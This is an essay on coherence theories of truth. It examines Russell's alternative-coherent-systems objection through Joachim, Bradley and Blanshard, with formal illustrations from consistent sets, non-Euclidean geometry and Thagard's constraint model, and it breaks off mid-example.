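# The alternative coherent systems objection to coherence theories of truth

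## What coherence theories of truth claim

According to a coherence theory of truth, a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of propositions. According to its traditional rival, the correspondence theory, a proposition is true if and only if it agrees with how the world is. For example, if "the cat is on the mat" is true, the correspondence theory explains its truth by the cat and the mat, while a coherence theory explains it by how the proposition fits with other propositions. Coherence theories are usually associated with British idealists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as F. H. Bradley and Harold Joachim, with their American follower Brand Blanshard, and with some logical positivists of the 1930s, chiefly Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel.

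The best-known objection to these theories goes back to a 1907 paper by Bertrand Russell. Many sets of propositions are coherent, and some of these sets contradict one another, so coherence alone seems unable to settle which set is true. How serious this objection is depends on what a philosopher claims about coherence, and philosophers have used the name "coherence theory of truth" for quite different claims.

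### The schema and its two blanks

The definition above follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*. It is a schema, and to turn it into a theory, one has to state what relation coherence is and which propositions make up the specified set.

Some early coherentists took coherence to be plain consistency. This cannot be right, because "the jar holds forty beans" and "the jar holds forty-one beans" are each consistent with a specified set such as the propositions of geometry, yet they cannot both be true. Later versions therefore require more than consistency. On one version, a proposition coheres with a set if members of the set entail it, strictly or in some looser sense. On another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Bradley, coherence is mutual explanatory support.

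Blanshard had the strictest requirements for coherence. *Against Truth as Coherence* (Woleński 1996) quotes his description of an ideal system, in which every proposition follows from the others jointly and even from each of them singly. He thought Euclidean geometry came closer to this ideal than any other existing system, but he considered it a defect that none of Euclid's postulates follows from the rest. Woleński, a logician, replies that independence is a virtue in a set of axioms. Nicholas Rescher, whose 1973 book revived the subject, had the much weaker requirement that a coherent set be consistent and cover as much of the available data as possible.

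Coherentists generally agree that the specified set consists of propositions that somebody believes or holds true, but they disagree about whose beliefs count, and at what time. Proposals range from the beliefs of actual people now, through the beliefs that inquirers would reach at the end of their research, to the beliefs of an omniscient being.

Woleński describes coherence as consistency plus something else, which must pick out one system from the many consistent ones. Without this addition, the theory cannot answer Russell's objection. A coherentist can supply it by requiring a tighter relation than consistency or by restricting the set of propositions with which a true proposition must cohere.

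Coherence and correspondence theories disagree about which relation makes a proposition true and about what the proposition must be related to. In coherence theories it is other propositions, and in correspondence theories it is objective features of the world. Both kinds of theory hold that there is something about truth to analyse, which deflationary theories deny.

### Truth, justification and the test of truth

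*Coherence as a Test for Truth* (Stern 2004) distinguishes the coherence theory of truth from two other views that go by the same name.

The coherence theory of justification responds to a regress problem. Someone who gives a reason for a belief can be asked for a reason for that reason, and so on without end. Foundationalists stop the regress with basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists about justification hold instead that a belief is justified by its place in a coherent system. This view leaves open what truth is. Laurence BonJour, who defended it in the 1980s before giving it up, combined it with a correspondence theory of truth and argued that coherence makes correspondence likely.

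The tenet that coherence is a test of truth is a claim about method. According to this claim, people deciding what to accept do and must ask which option makes their whole picture of the world more coherent. Stern finds this claim in Bradley's 1909 essay "On Truth and Coherence". For example, someone looks out of the window, sees rain and infers that the roof will soon leak. A moment later the drops look like midges. The two perceptions conflict and neither is guaranteed to be correct, so the observer keeps the one that brings more order to his other beliefs.

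Stern supports this reading by pointing out that Bradley attacked foundationalism because it offered an argument for infallible beliefs, whereas a modern coherentist attacks the idea of infallible beliefs in order to refute foundationalism. Bradley's approach makes sense if his subject was the test of truth, since a coherence test would be unnecessary if perception and memory were infallible. Stern concedes that fallible sources could in principle err without conflicting, though in practice memories clash with other memories and one sense with another. This matters because a coherence test can only catch errors that produce disagreement.

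The two views are distinct. A moderate foundationalist holds that perceptual beliefs can be justified without support from other beliefs, even though they are fallible. If that is right, the coherence theory of justification is wrong. But the moderate foundationalist still has to sort accurate perceptions from inaccurate ones, and so needs something like Bradley's test.

Blanshard argued at length in *The Nature of Thought* (1939) that coherence is the test of truth. Nobody can now compare "the battle of Hastings was fought in 1066" with the battle, only with other statements in chronicles and history books. Blanshard thought that judgements about the present are also tested against other judgements, even when someone looks to see whether the cat is on the mat. Recognising a cat and a mat takes a good deal of earlier learning, so he held that what the observer treats as bare fact is already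 a judgement. The encyclopedia article *Coherence Theory of Truth* raises two good objections. One is that Blanshard confuses the cat that someone perceives with the perceiving of it. The other is that agreement with a second judgement supports the first only because people already have independent grounds for thinking the second one true.

A philosopher can accept coherence as a test of truth without accepting the coherence theory of truth. In a passage that Stern quotes from *Idealism: A Critical Survey* (1934), A. C. Ewing was inclined to accept coherence, or something very like it, as the criterion of truth, but was "not able to accept the theory as an account of the nature of truth".

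Scholars dispute whether the other early coherentists were as cautious. Cohen (1978), in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, argues against Rescher that the idealists were trying to explain the nature of truth from the start. His case is strong for Joachim, who wrote that a criterion of truth "is not what we require" and that he wanted to know what truth is. The disagreement with Stern about Blanshard is smaller than it looks, because Stern accepts that Blanshard in 1939 also took truth to consist in coherence. Stern claims only that Blanshard started from the test of truth and reached its nature afterwards.

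Bradley is hard to classify. He wrote that truth must be true of something other than itself, which sounds like correspondence, but also that on his view it would be senseless to speak of truth as copying reality. Cohen concludes that he held the full coherence theory, though Stern reports that most specialists now deny this. Candlish and Damnjanovic go further in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*. They say that the label seems to have been Russell's own, and that the idealists he applied it to held an identity theory, on which a truth is reality itself rather than something that fits reality or other truths.

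### Why philosophers adopted the theory

The older motive is metaphysical. Idealists deny the common assumption that a belief is one thing and whatever makes it true is another. If reality consists of experience or ideas, and so is something like a great collection of beliefs, a belief cannot be true by matching something of a wholly different kind. It can only be true by fitting with other beliefs. Because fit comes in degrees, idealists usually concluded that truth does too.

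Bradley held that reality is a single whole and that every judgement distorts it by dividing it. Someone who says that these apples are hard and sour has separated the hardness from the sourness and both from the apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Herbert Bradley* (1996) explains that a perfect truth would have to leave nothing out, so it would have to be identical with the whole of reality and would no longer be a judgement. This is why Candlish and Damnjanovic read Bradley as identifying truth with reality. On their reading, truth is coherent only because reality happens to be. Taken to its conclusion, then, the idealist argument may not lead to the schema at all. Few philosophers make this argument today, because few are idealists.

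The other motive is the thought that nobody can step outside their own beliefs and compare them with the facts, because any attempt to check a belief produces another belief. Neurath and Hempel argued in this way, and the argument does not require idealism. Its premise is that we can only ever know that a proposition coheres with our beliefs, never that it corresponds to reality, and its conclusion is that truth is coherence.

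The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two weaknesses in this argument. It assumes a coherence theory of justification, so every objection to that theory also applies to it. Worse, its conclusion does not follow, because a proposition may correspond to reality even if nobody can know whether it does. A correspondence theorist can accept that nobody can know this and add that some truths may be unknowable, or can argue, as Donald Davidson did, that coherence is good evidence of correspondence.

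James Young tried to close the gap in 1995 with a claim about meaning. He takes the truth conditions of a proposition to be the conditions under which speakers make a practice of asserting it. Speakers can only make a practice of asserting something under conditions that they can recognise as justifying it. If they cannot get outside their beliefs, the only such condition is coherence with those beliefs. The truth of the proposition then consists in that coherence. The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on its first premise. Anyone who thinks that people understand sentences whose truth they could never recognise, such as a sentence about the exact number of hairs on Caesar's head, will reject that premise and the conclusion with it.

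### Blanshard's argument from test to nature

Blanshard rejected Ewing's separation of the test of truth from the nature of truth. His argument is usually reconstructed as follows. If truth consists in correspondence to objective facts, then even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might not match the facts, so coherence is not a test of truth. But coherence is the test of truth, so truth does not consist in correspondence.

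This argument already involves the worry about rival systems. Russell objected to coherence theories on the grounds that a coherent set might be false. Blanshard used the same possibility against correspondence theories, arguing that if truth is something other than coherence, a set can be coherent without being true.

Rescher replied that the test of truth can differ from what truth consists in without making the test a bad one. A thermometer is a good test for fever, even though fever does not consist in a thermometer reading and thermometers are occasionally wrong. Blanshard's argument works only if "test" means an infallible test, and his examples of historians, scientists and people watching a cat do not show that coherence is infallible. In *Truth as Ideal Coherence*, Rescher (1987) quotes a related point from the philosopher Arthur Pap, that people may accept a statement as true because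 of its logical relations to other statements without meaning those relations when they call it true.

Blanshard's own wording, which Stern reproduces, suggests a subtler argument. He admits that we can't argue directly from the test of truth to its nature, so he argues indirectly. Anyone who accepts coherence as the test must apply it everywhere, including to theories of truth. Blanshard says that a coherence test combined with a correspondence theory then fails because the combination is itself incoherent.

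BonJour found this circular, because a sceptic who doubts that coherence leads to truth will not be persuaded by a definition of truth whose only recommendation is that it suits the coherence test. Stern answers that Blanshard was not addressing the sceptic. On Stern's reading, Blanshard assumed that the test works, as people do in ordinary inquiry, and argued that the best explanation of its success is that truth is coherence.

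On Stern's reading, the argument is not circular, but it is weaker than Blanshard needed, because other explanations are possible. Coherence would also be a reliable guide to truth if reality itself formed a coherent system and true beliefs corresponded to it. Blanshard considered this alternative in 1939 and thought one had to go further. By 1980, in a reply to Rescher, he had accepted it, and with it something very like a correspondence theory.

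### What rival systems threaten

Coherence theories are most vulnerable to the objection when they offer a definition of truth. Suppose that two systems both meet the definition's conditions, and that one contains a proposition while the other contains its negation. The definition then makes both the proposition and its negation true. One possible pair of such systems is enough for the objection, because a definition has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones. The coherentist can escape only by changing "a coherent system" to "the coherent system" and explaining which system that is. If the explanation is "the one that matches the facts", the theory becomes a correspondence theory.

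Rival coherent systems do not lead the coherence theory of justification into contradiction, because justified beliefs are sometimes false, so two people can be justified in conflicting beliefs. But most philosophers think that justification should make truth more likely. If there are many coherent systems, and at most one is wholly true, then belonging to a coherent system seems a poor reason to think a belief is true. Coherentists can add that the system must draw on experience, but Stern notes that they then seem to admit that experience justifies beliefs too.

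The objection is least threatening to the claim that coherence is a fallible test of truth. That claim can hold however many coherent fictions there are, provided that inquirers can tell apart the rivals they actually face. Bradley applied his test to the material of perception and memory, and no one perceives or remembers a novel's plot as fact. Stern argues that Bradley could require this material without treating any single perception as infallible. The test fails when two systems accommodate equally well everything that anyone has observed. It then cannot decide between them, which is less serious than endorsing a contradiction but still serious for a philosopher who says, as Blanshard did, that coherence is the only test of truth. If coherence is supposed to be an infallible test, as the short version of Blanshard's argument requires, a single pair of rivals that pass it refutes the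 claim, just as it refutes the definition of truth as coherence.

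## Russell's objection and the text it comes from

Russell wrote his 1907 paper against Joachim's *The Nature of Truth* (1906). Joachim was a tutor at Merton College, Oxford, and drew heavily on Bradley and Hegel. His book examined the main accounts of truth and found fault with all of them, including the coherence account he preferred. He expected that this account might not survive every criticism, but he thought it went deeper than its competitors. In the preface he calls the book critical in character and negative in result.

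### Joachim's significant whole

Joachim begins with the rough idea that whatever can be conceived is true. To conceive something, in his sense, is to hold many elements together because their contents require one another. He calls the result a "significant whole", in which all the elements "reciprocally involve one another", and he identifies truth with the systematic coherence of such a whole. Conceiving is different from picturing. Anyone can picture a centaur, but nobody can work out how its internal organs would function without contradicting what is known of anatomy and physiology. People once found it hard to picture the antipodes, yet anyone who understands the solar system has to accept that they exist.

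This differs from Descartes's picture of knowledge, in which self-evident truths come first, all others are linked to them in a chain, and each is true by itself. Joachim wanted a system "not of truths, but of truth", because he thought that a proposition loses its significance outside the system. On his view, therefore, no single judgement is wholly true, and even "2 + 2 = 4" is true only to some degree when it stands alone.

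Joachim also distinguished coherence from consistency. He observed that people occasionally manage to lie consistently, and that reasoning can be free of contradiction and still lack the coherence he identified with truth.

Joachim held that there can be only one fully self-contained whole, a complete experience that no human being will ever have. Human knowledge shares in its truth without ever reaching it. On this view the problem of rival systems should not arise, since incomplete systems are not fully coherent and there is only one complete system. But his argument for uniqueness is thin. He says that nothing short of a completely whole experience could be self-contained in the required sense, which rules out partial systems but leaves open the possibility of a second complete one.

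If every judgement is partly true, Joachim also has to explain what a mistake is. He answers that a person errs by taking a partial truth for the unqualified truth. The error lies in the person's confidence in the judgement.

### The two uses of Bishop Stubbs

Russell had already reviewed the book twice when he published "On the Nature of Truth" (1907) in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*. In 1910 he reprinted the first two of its three sections, almost unchanged, as "The Monistic Theory of Truth" in *Philosophical Essays*. The new title refers to the doctrine that there is only one truth, which Russell connected with the doctrine that reality is one.

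The passage about rival systems takes up only a few sentences of the essay. Griffin, who has studied Russell's exchanges with Joachim, identifies the main argument as the claim that the coherence theory is equivalent to the doctrine of internal relations, which holds that every relation is grounded in the natures of the things it relates. In *Russell on Truth*, Asay quotes Russell's example from 1906. If A is the father of B, then being B's father is part of A's nature, and nobody can really think of A without thinking of B. Since everything is related to everything else, nobody can think anything quite truly without thinking the whole truth. Russell spent the second half of the 1910 essay arguing that the doctrine is false.

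In the first half Russell made four objections to the theory itself, two of which have nothing to do with Stubbs. One is that if no partial truth is quite true, the statements that make up Joachim's theory are not quite true either, and conclusions drawn from them may depend on whatever is false in them. In Asay's example, if the belief that penguins are flightless birds is only partly true, it is unclear whether one may infer from it that penguins are birds. The other is that if it is only partly true that the whole has parts, it is not really a whole.

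Russell's other two objections concern error and the uniqueness of the whole. He illustrated both with William Stubbs, a historian and respectable Anglican bishop who had died in 1901.

Russell first mentioned Bishop Stubbs in his objection about error. If someone asserts with complete confidence that Stubbs used to wear episcopal gaiters, this is an error by Joachim's criterion, because the speaker takes a partial truth for an unqualified one. But if a follower of Joachim asserts that Stubbs was hanged for murder, while remembering that all finite truth is only partly true, this is not an error by the same criterion. Russell added that, in a murder trial, either verdict would be right if the jurors remembered Joachim's theory and wrong if they forgot it. He concluded that "A murdered B" is true or false in a sense that does not depend on whether anyone regards it as a partial truth.

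Russell directs this argument at Joachim's account of error. It does not involve a second coherent system, and it would be just as strong if only one coherent system were possible. Russell valued it enough to reprint it half a century later in *My Philosophical Development* (1959).

Russell used Stubbs a second time to answer a possible reply. A defender of Joachim might say that nobody who remembers the theory would assert that Stubbs was hanged, because the assertion clashes with known facts and so cannot fit into the whole. Russell remarked that the theory had not saved Hegel from a mistake about the number of the planets, but this was not his main argument. He was asking how the theory explains the meaning of error, and a method for avoiding errors does not answer that question. He argued that the hanging fails to fit only because it is inconsistent with something known, and therefore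 true. It might still fit with other false propositions. Russell saw no evidence that a system of false propositions could not be, "as in a good novel", just as coherent as the whole truth.

This passage is the source of what philosophers now call the "Bishop Stubbs objection", a name that The Philosophers' Magazine describes as canonical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the specification objection and uses the example of Jane Austen being hanged, rather than Stubbs.

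Russell says only that it "may be" possible to construct a coherent whole of false propositions, and he does not construct one. A novel would not qualify, because it leaves most questions about its world unanswered, and Joachim's whole leaves none. Russell offered a better candidate in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), which mentions Leibniz's idea of many possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, so a full description of one would be consistent and leave nothing out. Even there, Russell complained only that coherentists had not tried to show that a consistent whole of false propositions is impossible.

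### The version of 1912

Most readers meet the objection in "Truth and Falsehood", chapter XII of Russell's introductory book *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By then he had dropped the discussion of partial truth. He describes the coherence theory as the view that a truth is part of one "completely rounded system", and he gives three reasons for doubting that there is only one such system.

Russell first suggests that a novelist with enough imagination might invent a past for the world that fits everything people now know and yet differs from the real past. This case is harder for the coherentist than the hanging of Stubbs, because known facts rule out the hanging but not the invented past.

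Russell's next example comes from science, where two or more hypotheses often account for all the known facts on some subject. Scientists then look for facts that would rule out all but one, though they may not find any. His last example, from philosophy, is that life may be one long dream. He thought this was consistent with the known facts, but saw no reason to prefer it to the ordinary view that other people and things exist.

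These examples are stronger objections to some coherence theories than to others. The scientific case is a serious problem for anyone who defines truth as coherence with what people believe now, because both hypotheses may cohere with those beliefs. It is less of a problem for Joachim, whose ideal whole includes undiscovered facts, because two hypotheses that agree about the known facts may disagree about the rest. The dream hypothesis is harder to dismiss in this way, because further experience could be part of the dream too.

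Russell concluded that the definition fails because "there is no proof that there can be only one coherent system". Without that proof, nobody is entitled to speak of "the coherent system", but the definition could still be correct. To refute it, Russell needed the stronger claim that two conflicting systems could both be coherent.

Russell could not have relied on his general requirements for a theory of truth to rule out coherence theories. One of these requirements is that the truth of a belief must depend on something outside the belief, as the belief that Charles I died on the scaffold depends on what happened to the king. Russell thought this led to the correspondence theory. But a person's other beliefs are also outside any one belief, so a coherence theory can meet the requirement as he words it. The argument from rival systems is therefore more important to the chapter than its brevity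 suggests.

Russell still allowed that coherence is often an important test of truth once we know some truths. As Asay explains Russell's position, a true proposition coheres with all other true propositions because it is true, whereas the coherentist has to say that it is true because it coheres.

### The objection from the laws of logic

In the same chapter, Russell makes a separate objection that does not require rival systems. He says that two propositions are coherent when both may be true and incoherent when at least one must be false. "This tree is a beech" and "this tree is not a beech" are incoherent because of the law of contradiction, under which a proposition and its negation cannot both be true. If we suppose this law false, nothing is incoherent with anything else. Russell concludes that the laws of logic form the framework within which people test for coherence, so the test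 cannot establish them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on the coherentist's behalf that the law of contradiction can be true for the same reason as any other truth, because it coheres with a system of beliefs. People believe that they can reason and communicate, and that they could not do so without something like this law. Coherentists do not suppose that the law is false, so they need not worry about what would follow if it were.

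This reply shows that a coherentist can give some account of why the law is true. I doubt it removes the whole difficulty, because judging that the law fits with other beliefs already requires a standard of fit, and Russell was asking where that standard comes from.

Russell's explanation of coherence also raises a circularity problem. If "coherent" means "possibly true together", then defining truth as coherence defines truth in terms of truth. A coherentist can avoid this by explaining coherence in some other way, and Joachim never accepted Russell's explanation. But most accounts of coherence include consistency, and propositions are usually said to be consistent if they could all be true.

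### The argument in numbered steps

Russell never set out the argument about rival systems formally. It can take the following form:

1. A proposition is true if and only if it belongs to some coherent system.
2. There could be two coherent systems, one containing "Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder" and the other containing "Bishop Stubbs was not hanged for murder".
3. If there were two such systems, both propositions would be true.
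4. A proposition and its negation cannot both be true.
5. So premise 1 is not a correct definition of truth, because a correct definition would hold in every possible case.

The numbered argument is valid and goes a little further than Russell's 1907 text, which concludes only that the theory has no explanation of the difference between true and false. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that coherentists have no grounds for calling one of the two propositions false. Both of those versions rely on our already knowing which proposition is false, whereas the contradiction in the numbered argument follows whatever happened to Stubbs.

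Joachim would reject premise 2, because he thought only one system could be fully coherent. A coherentist who accepts that rival systems are possible has three choices.

One option is to accept that both propositions about Stubbs are true and give up premise 4. This is an especially bad choice for a coherentist because, as Russell's argument about the laws of logic shows, someone who lets a proposition and its negation both be true can no longer explain why any two propositions fail to cohere.

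A coherence theorist could also make truth relative to a system. "Stubbs was hanged for murder" is then true in the novel and false in the history books, and the contradiction disappears. But nearly any proposition that does not contradict itself is true in some system, so calling it true in this sense tells us very little. Relative truth would not help Russell's jury either. The jurors want to know whether the accused man killed someone, and they already know that he did in one story and did not in another.

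The remaining choice is to define truth as coherence with one named system alone. The theory then no longer includes Premise 1, so the argument does not apply.

### The "more usual meaning" of truth

Russell thought coherentists could not select one coherent system over the others without relying on the ordinary notion of truth. He wrote that the theory presupposes "a more usual meaning" of truth and falsehood that it cannot explain.

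The coherentist says that the proposition "Stubbs was hanged" does not belong in the system because it clashes with other things known about the bishop. But a thorough novelist could invent a victim, a trial and newspaper reports of the execution, all of which clash with the proposition that Stubbs was not hanged. Coherence favours neither proposition until the coherentist has decided which others to count. If he counts the historical ones because people know them, he counts them because they are true. This "true" cannot mean "coheres with the chosen system", because he is still choosing the system.

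I think this is the most important part of Russell's case because it applies even to someone who avoids the contradiction by naming one system. It applies whenever the coherentist picks out the system with words such as "known" or "factual". Joachim picked it out by appealing to experience, and Russell replied that experience helps only if it already consists in knowing particular truths.

The charge does not obviously apply to a description such as "the propositions that people believe", which does not use the word "true" or any word that clearly depends on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the coherentist's natural reply to Russell is to select the system this way, which rules out the set of propositions in which Jane Austen was hanged because nobody believes it. To answer this, an opponent must also argue that selecting a system by what people believe relies on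 truth in the ordinary sense.

### Whether Russell hit his target

According to premise 1, membership of any coherent system is enough for truth. There is no good evidence that any of the British idealists believed this. Joachim did not, because he denied that consistency was enough and insisted there was only one significant whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that coherentists do not take truth to be coherence with an arbitrarily chosen set.

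Russell knew that Joachim allowed only one coherent whole, because he quotes the passage that says so in his 1907 paper. In *The Analysis of Mind* he describes Joachim as holding that any set of propositions short of the whole truth is internally inconsistent, and that even a single false proposition contradicts itself. So it is fairer to read Russell as challenging Joachim to prove that only one system is possible. On this reading, Russell neither misrepresented nor refuted Joachim, but found a claim on which the theory depends and for which Joachim had given almost no argument.

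In *Truth and Coherence*, a chapter drafted in the late 1920s and published by Rescher and Majer in 1991, Frank Ramsey describes the theory as making the truth of a belief depend on how far it forms part of "a coherent system". This wording allows for more than one such system, whereas Joachim had only one in mind. Ramsey found the theory "very easy to reduce to absurdity" and wondered how anyone could still hold it after Russell's amusing essay. In another draft he called Russell's argument "a conclusive refutation".

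Ramsey complained that deriving an absurdity from a theory does not show where the reasoning behind the theory first went wrong. Russell blamed the doctrine of internal relations, but Ramsey thought that some of the coherentists' arguments came from simpler confusions that ordinary people share with metaphysicians. He was right that the doctrine cannot be the whole explanation, because the argument that persuaded Neurath and Hempel, that nobody can step outside their own beliefs, does not depend on it.

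Candlish and Damnjanovic cite Ramsey's verdict as evidence of how far Russell's version had displaced the original, and they call the coherence theory a straw man that took on a life of its own. In 1908, after Russell's paper, G. F. Stout used the word "coherence" for the idealists' view, and Bradley adopted it in his reply to Stout in place of his own word, "system". Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that the idealists could not have meant a relation between separate propositions, because they denied that reality or truth divides into separate items. In *The Myth of the Coherence Theory of Truth*, Damnjanovic and Candlish also claim that none of the philosophers usually labelled coherence theorists held the theory.

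Joachim's text supports Candlish and Damnjanovic on the main point. He says that the significant whole has no parts, if parts are fixed constituents that exist apart from the process of the whole. The schema "a proposition is true if and only if it coheres with a specified set" hardly fits a philosopher who thought that no single proposition is wholly true. But he also wrote that truth "in its essential nature" is systematic coherence. Candlish and Damnjanovic treat such remarks as slips by an identity theorist. That reading is possible, but the sentence is central to Joachim's account, so it is hard to regard as a slip.

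The historical dispute does not decide whether the argument is any good. A definition can be wrong even if nobody has ever defended it.

Candlish and Damnjanovic consider Russell's point about the "more usual meaning" of truth acute. Coherentists often talk as though people were confined within their beliefs, which suggests that there is a world outside, but then treat that world as irrelevant to truth. If they gave up the outside world, the preferred set of judgements would be all of reality, and a judgement would be true simply by belonging to it. Candlish and Damnjanovic conclude that a coherence theory, when thought through, becomes an identity theory.

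They also propose a test. It makes little sense to say, "I know that this corresponds to reality, but is it true?", but it makes good sense to say, "I know that this belongs to the preferred set, but is it true?" This suggests that belonging to a set is not what people mean by truth, however carefully the coherentist chooses the set. The test is not decisive, because a correct analysis can be surprising. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O before chemists found out that it was. But a coherentist who relies on this comparison needs evidence that truth is membership in the preferred set, as the chemists had evidence that water is H₂O.

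## Why a stricter kind of coherence still leaves rivals

Joachim thought coherence was so strict that two conflicting systems could not both be coherent, but he gave little argument for this. Other philosophers and cognitive scientists have defined coherence more exactly, as consistency, mutual entailment, explanatory fit or probabilistic support. We can check whether only one system meets an exact definition.

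### Counting the consistent systems

Consistency is the weakest of these relations. To see how many systems it allows, take three propositions about Stubbs:

- p: Stubbs was hanged.
- q: The prison register records his hanging.
- r: Stubbs wore gaiters.

The propositions p, q and r are logically independent, so logic alone allows every combination of truth and falsity among them. A consistent set is maximally consistent if adding any other proposition of the language would make it inconsistent. If the language contains only p, q, r and the propositions built from them with "not", "and" and "or", a maximally consistent set must contain either p or its negation, and likewise for q and r. These choices also settle every compound proposition, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 maximally consistent sets. In general, n independent propositions give 2^n such sets, which is more than a million for twenty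 propositions.

| Set | p (hanged) | q (register) | r (gaiters) | Fits "p if and only if q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | yes |
| 2 | true | true | false | yes |
| 3 | true | false | true | no |
| 4 | true | false | false | no |
| 5 | false | true | true | no |
| 6 | false | true | false | no |
| 7 | false | false | true | yes |
| 8 | false | false | false | yes |

Adding the law "p if and only if q", which amounts to assuming that the register is reliable, removes the four sets in which the register is wrong. Fixing r as true then leaves sets 1 and 7. In set 1 Stubbs was hanged and the register records it, while in set 7 he was not hanged and the register has no such entry. Also fixing p as true leaves only set 1, which is the wrong one. Fixing p as false instead would have left set 7.

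Of these steps, adding the law comes closest to what coherentists mean by coherence, because it makes p and q depend on each other. But the law only ensures that p and q are both true or both false, without determining which.

Such laws can also come from the meanings of words. *Coherence, Consistency, Cogency* gives the example of "Tom is a bachelor" and "Tom is married", which are compatible in formal logic but not given the meaning of "bachelor". A notion of consistency that includes meanings therefore rules out more systems than formal logic does, but it does not determine whether Tom is married.

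The general result follows from Lindenbaum's lemma, which states that every consistent set of sentences is part of some maximally consistent set. The proof starts with the given set and goes through a list of all the sentences of the language, adding each one that is consistent with everything accepted so far. The final set is consistent because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many sentences, and so would already have been possible at some stage. If logic alone can neither prove nor refute a proposition, then the proposition and its negation are each consistent. Starting the procedure from each of them produces two maximally consistent sets that contradict each other.

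Woleński applies a similar argument to human knowledge. He calls a set of propositions "branchable" if one could consistently add some proposition to it or could instead consistently add that proposition's negation. In other words, a branchable set leaves some question open. Woleński assumes that our knowledge includes arithmetic, and by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic and a mechanically checkable list of axioms leaves some sentence undecided. Our knowledge is therefore branchable. The argument doesn't need Gödel's theorem, since ordinary ignorance about the past also leaves many questions open.

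Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle of logical positivists, gave his own version of Russell's objection in 1934, arguing that if consistency is the criterion of truth, a fairy story without contradictions is as true as a chemistry textbook. Most coherentists require more than consistency, but Woleński points out that a stricter relation usually still includes it, and that by Gödel's second theorem a sufficiently rich consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Such a system therefore cannot prove its own coherence either. This is a problem for coherentists who promise a mechanical test of truth, but much less of one for those who, like Bradley, offer a fallible test.

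### Blanshard's ideal and its mirror image

Blanshard's ideal system is as far from bare consistency as a coherence theory can get. Every proposition in it follows from the others jointly and from each of them singly, so anyone who changed one would have to change the rest.

Suppose first that each member only has to follow from the others taken together, as Ewing described the coherence ideal. This condition excludes none of the eight sets in the table. Set 1, for example, contains both p and "p and q", so p follows from the other members. The same reasoning applies to every member of every maximally consistent set.

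The condition is much stricter if each member has to follow from every other member taken alone. In ordinary logic, all the members are then equivalent, so the system repeats one claim in different words. No maximally consistent set meets this condition, because every such set contains both logical truths and substantive claims, and a logical truth does not entail a substantive claim.

Some smaller systems do meet the stricter condition, but they also have rivals. Suppose that A, B and C each entail the other two. If A entails B, then the negation of B entails the negation of A. So the negations of A, B and C also entail one another, and they form a system as tightly connected as the original. This second system is consistent as long as A could have been false. Mutual entailment therefore gives no reason to prefer the original system to the system of its negations.

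Blanshard could reply that by entailment he meant the kind of dependence described by the doctrine of internal relations, not entailment in formal logic. If everything depends on everything else in this way, Stubbs's fate, hanged or not, could not have been different unless the whole universe had been different. But there could still be a different universe in which everything is also interdependent. To exclude it, Blanshard would have to say that nothing could have been otherwise, so that every false proposition is impossible. There would then be only one coherent system, but only because no other reality was possible. Cohen quotes Blanshard as saying that coherence could hardly measure how faithful our thought is to reality unless reality itself were coherent.

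### Two geometries

Geometry is a good test because Blanshard considered Euclid's system the closest to his ideal. Under Euclid's parallel postulate, in its usual modern form, there is exactly one line through a point not on a given line that is parallel to the given line. In the geometry Nikolai Lobachevsky published in 1829, there is more than one such parallel.

Given Euclid's other assumptions, the parallel postulate is equivalent to several well-known claims, including Pythagoras's theorem and the claim that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles. A mathematician can therefore derive any of these claims from any other, as Blanshard wanted. But the negations of these claims are also equivalent to one another, so this part of Lobachevsky's geometry meets Blanshard's demand as well as Euclid's does. In Lobachevsky's geometry, a line has many parallels through any point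 not on it, the angles of a triangle add up to less than two right angles, and Pythagoras's theorem is false.

Lobachevsky's geometry also contains no hidden contradiction, unless Euclid's does too. Eugenio Beltrami showed in 1868 how to translate Lobachevsky's geometry into Euclid's. In one version of the translation, "point" means a point inside a circle and "line" means a chord of that circle. If a point is not on a given chord, many chords through that point never meet the given chord inside the circle. With suitable definitions of length and angle, all of Lobachevsky's theorems become Euclidean theorems about the circle, so a contradiction in his geometry would also be a contradiction in Euclid's.

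In pure mathematics, a coherentist can reasonably answer that the two geometries do not conflict, since each only describes what follows from its own axioms. *Coherence Theory of Truth* accepts that a mathematical statement can be true without cohering with some other mathematical system. But "physical space is Euclidean" and "physical space is Lobachevskian" do conflict, and neither geometry settles which is true. The same article contrasts the angles of a Lobachevskian triangle with the size of the field of Waterloo, which depends on what the world is like.

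Blanshard complained that Euclid's system was too abstract and left out almost everything about actual things. He could therefore say that geometry leaves a choice only because it is incomplete, and that a system including physics would not leave one. Adding physics may well settle the choice, but it would do so through measurements, not by connecting the axioms more closely.

### Thagard's constraints

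Entailment is a poor model for most reasoning about the world, because evidence rarely entails a hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, coherentists about justification prefer a holistic picture of knowledge to one modelled on Euclid's axioms. The philosopher Paul Thagard developed an exact version of such a picture, based on explanation, which *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) presents in a general form.

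They start with a finite set of elements, which may be propositions, and divide them into those to accept and those to reject. If two elements fit together, for example because one explains the other, there is a positive constraint between them. A division satisfies this constraint if it accepts both elements or rejects both. If two elements conflict, there is a negative constraint, and a division satisfies it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each constraint has a weight, and the coherence of a division is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies.

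Thagard and Verbeurgt illustrate this with four abstract elements, two of which are competing hypotheses. A burglary can serve as a concrete case. The hypothesis that the thief came in through the window explains both the broken glass and the missing silver. The competing hypothesis, that he came in through the door, explains only the missing silver. Each of these three explanatory links is a positive constraint, and the conflict between the hypotheses is a negative constraint.

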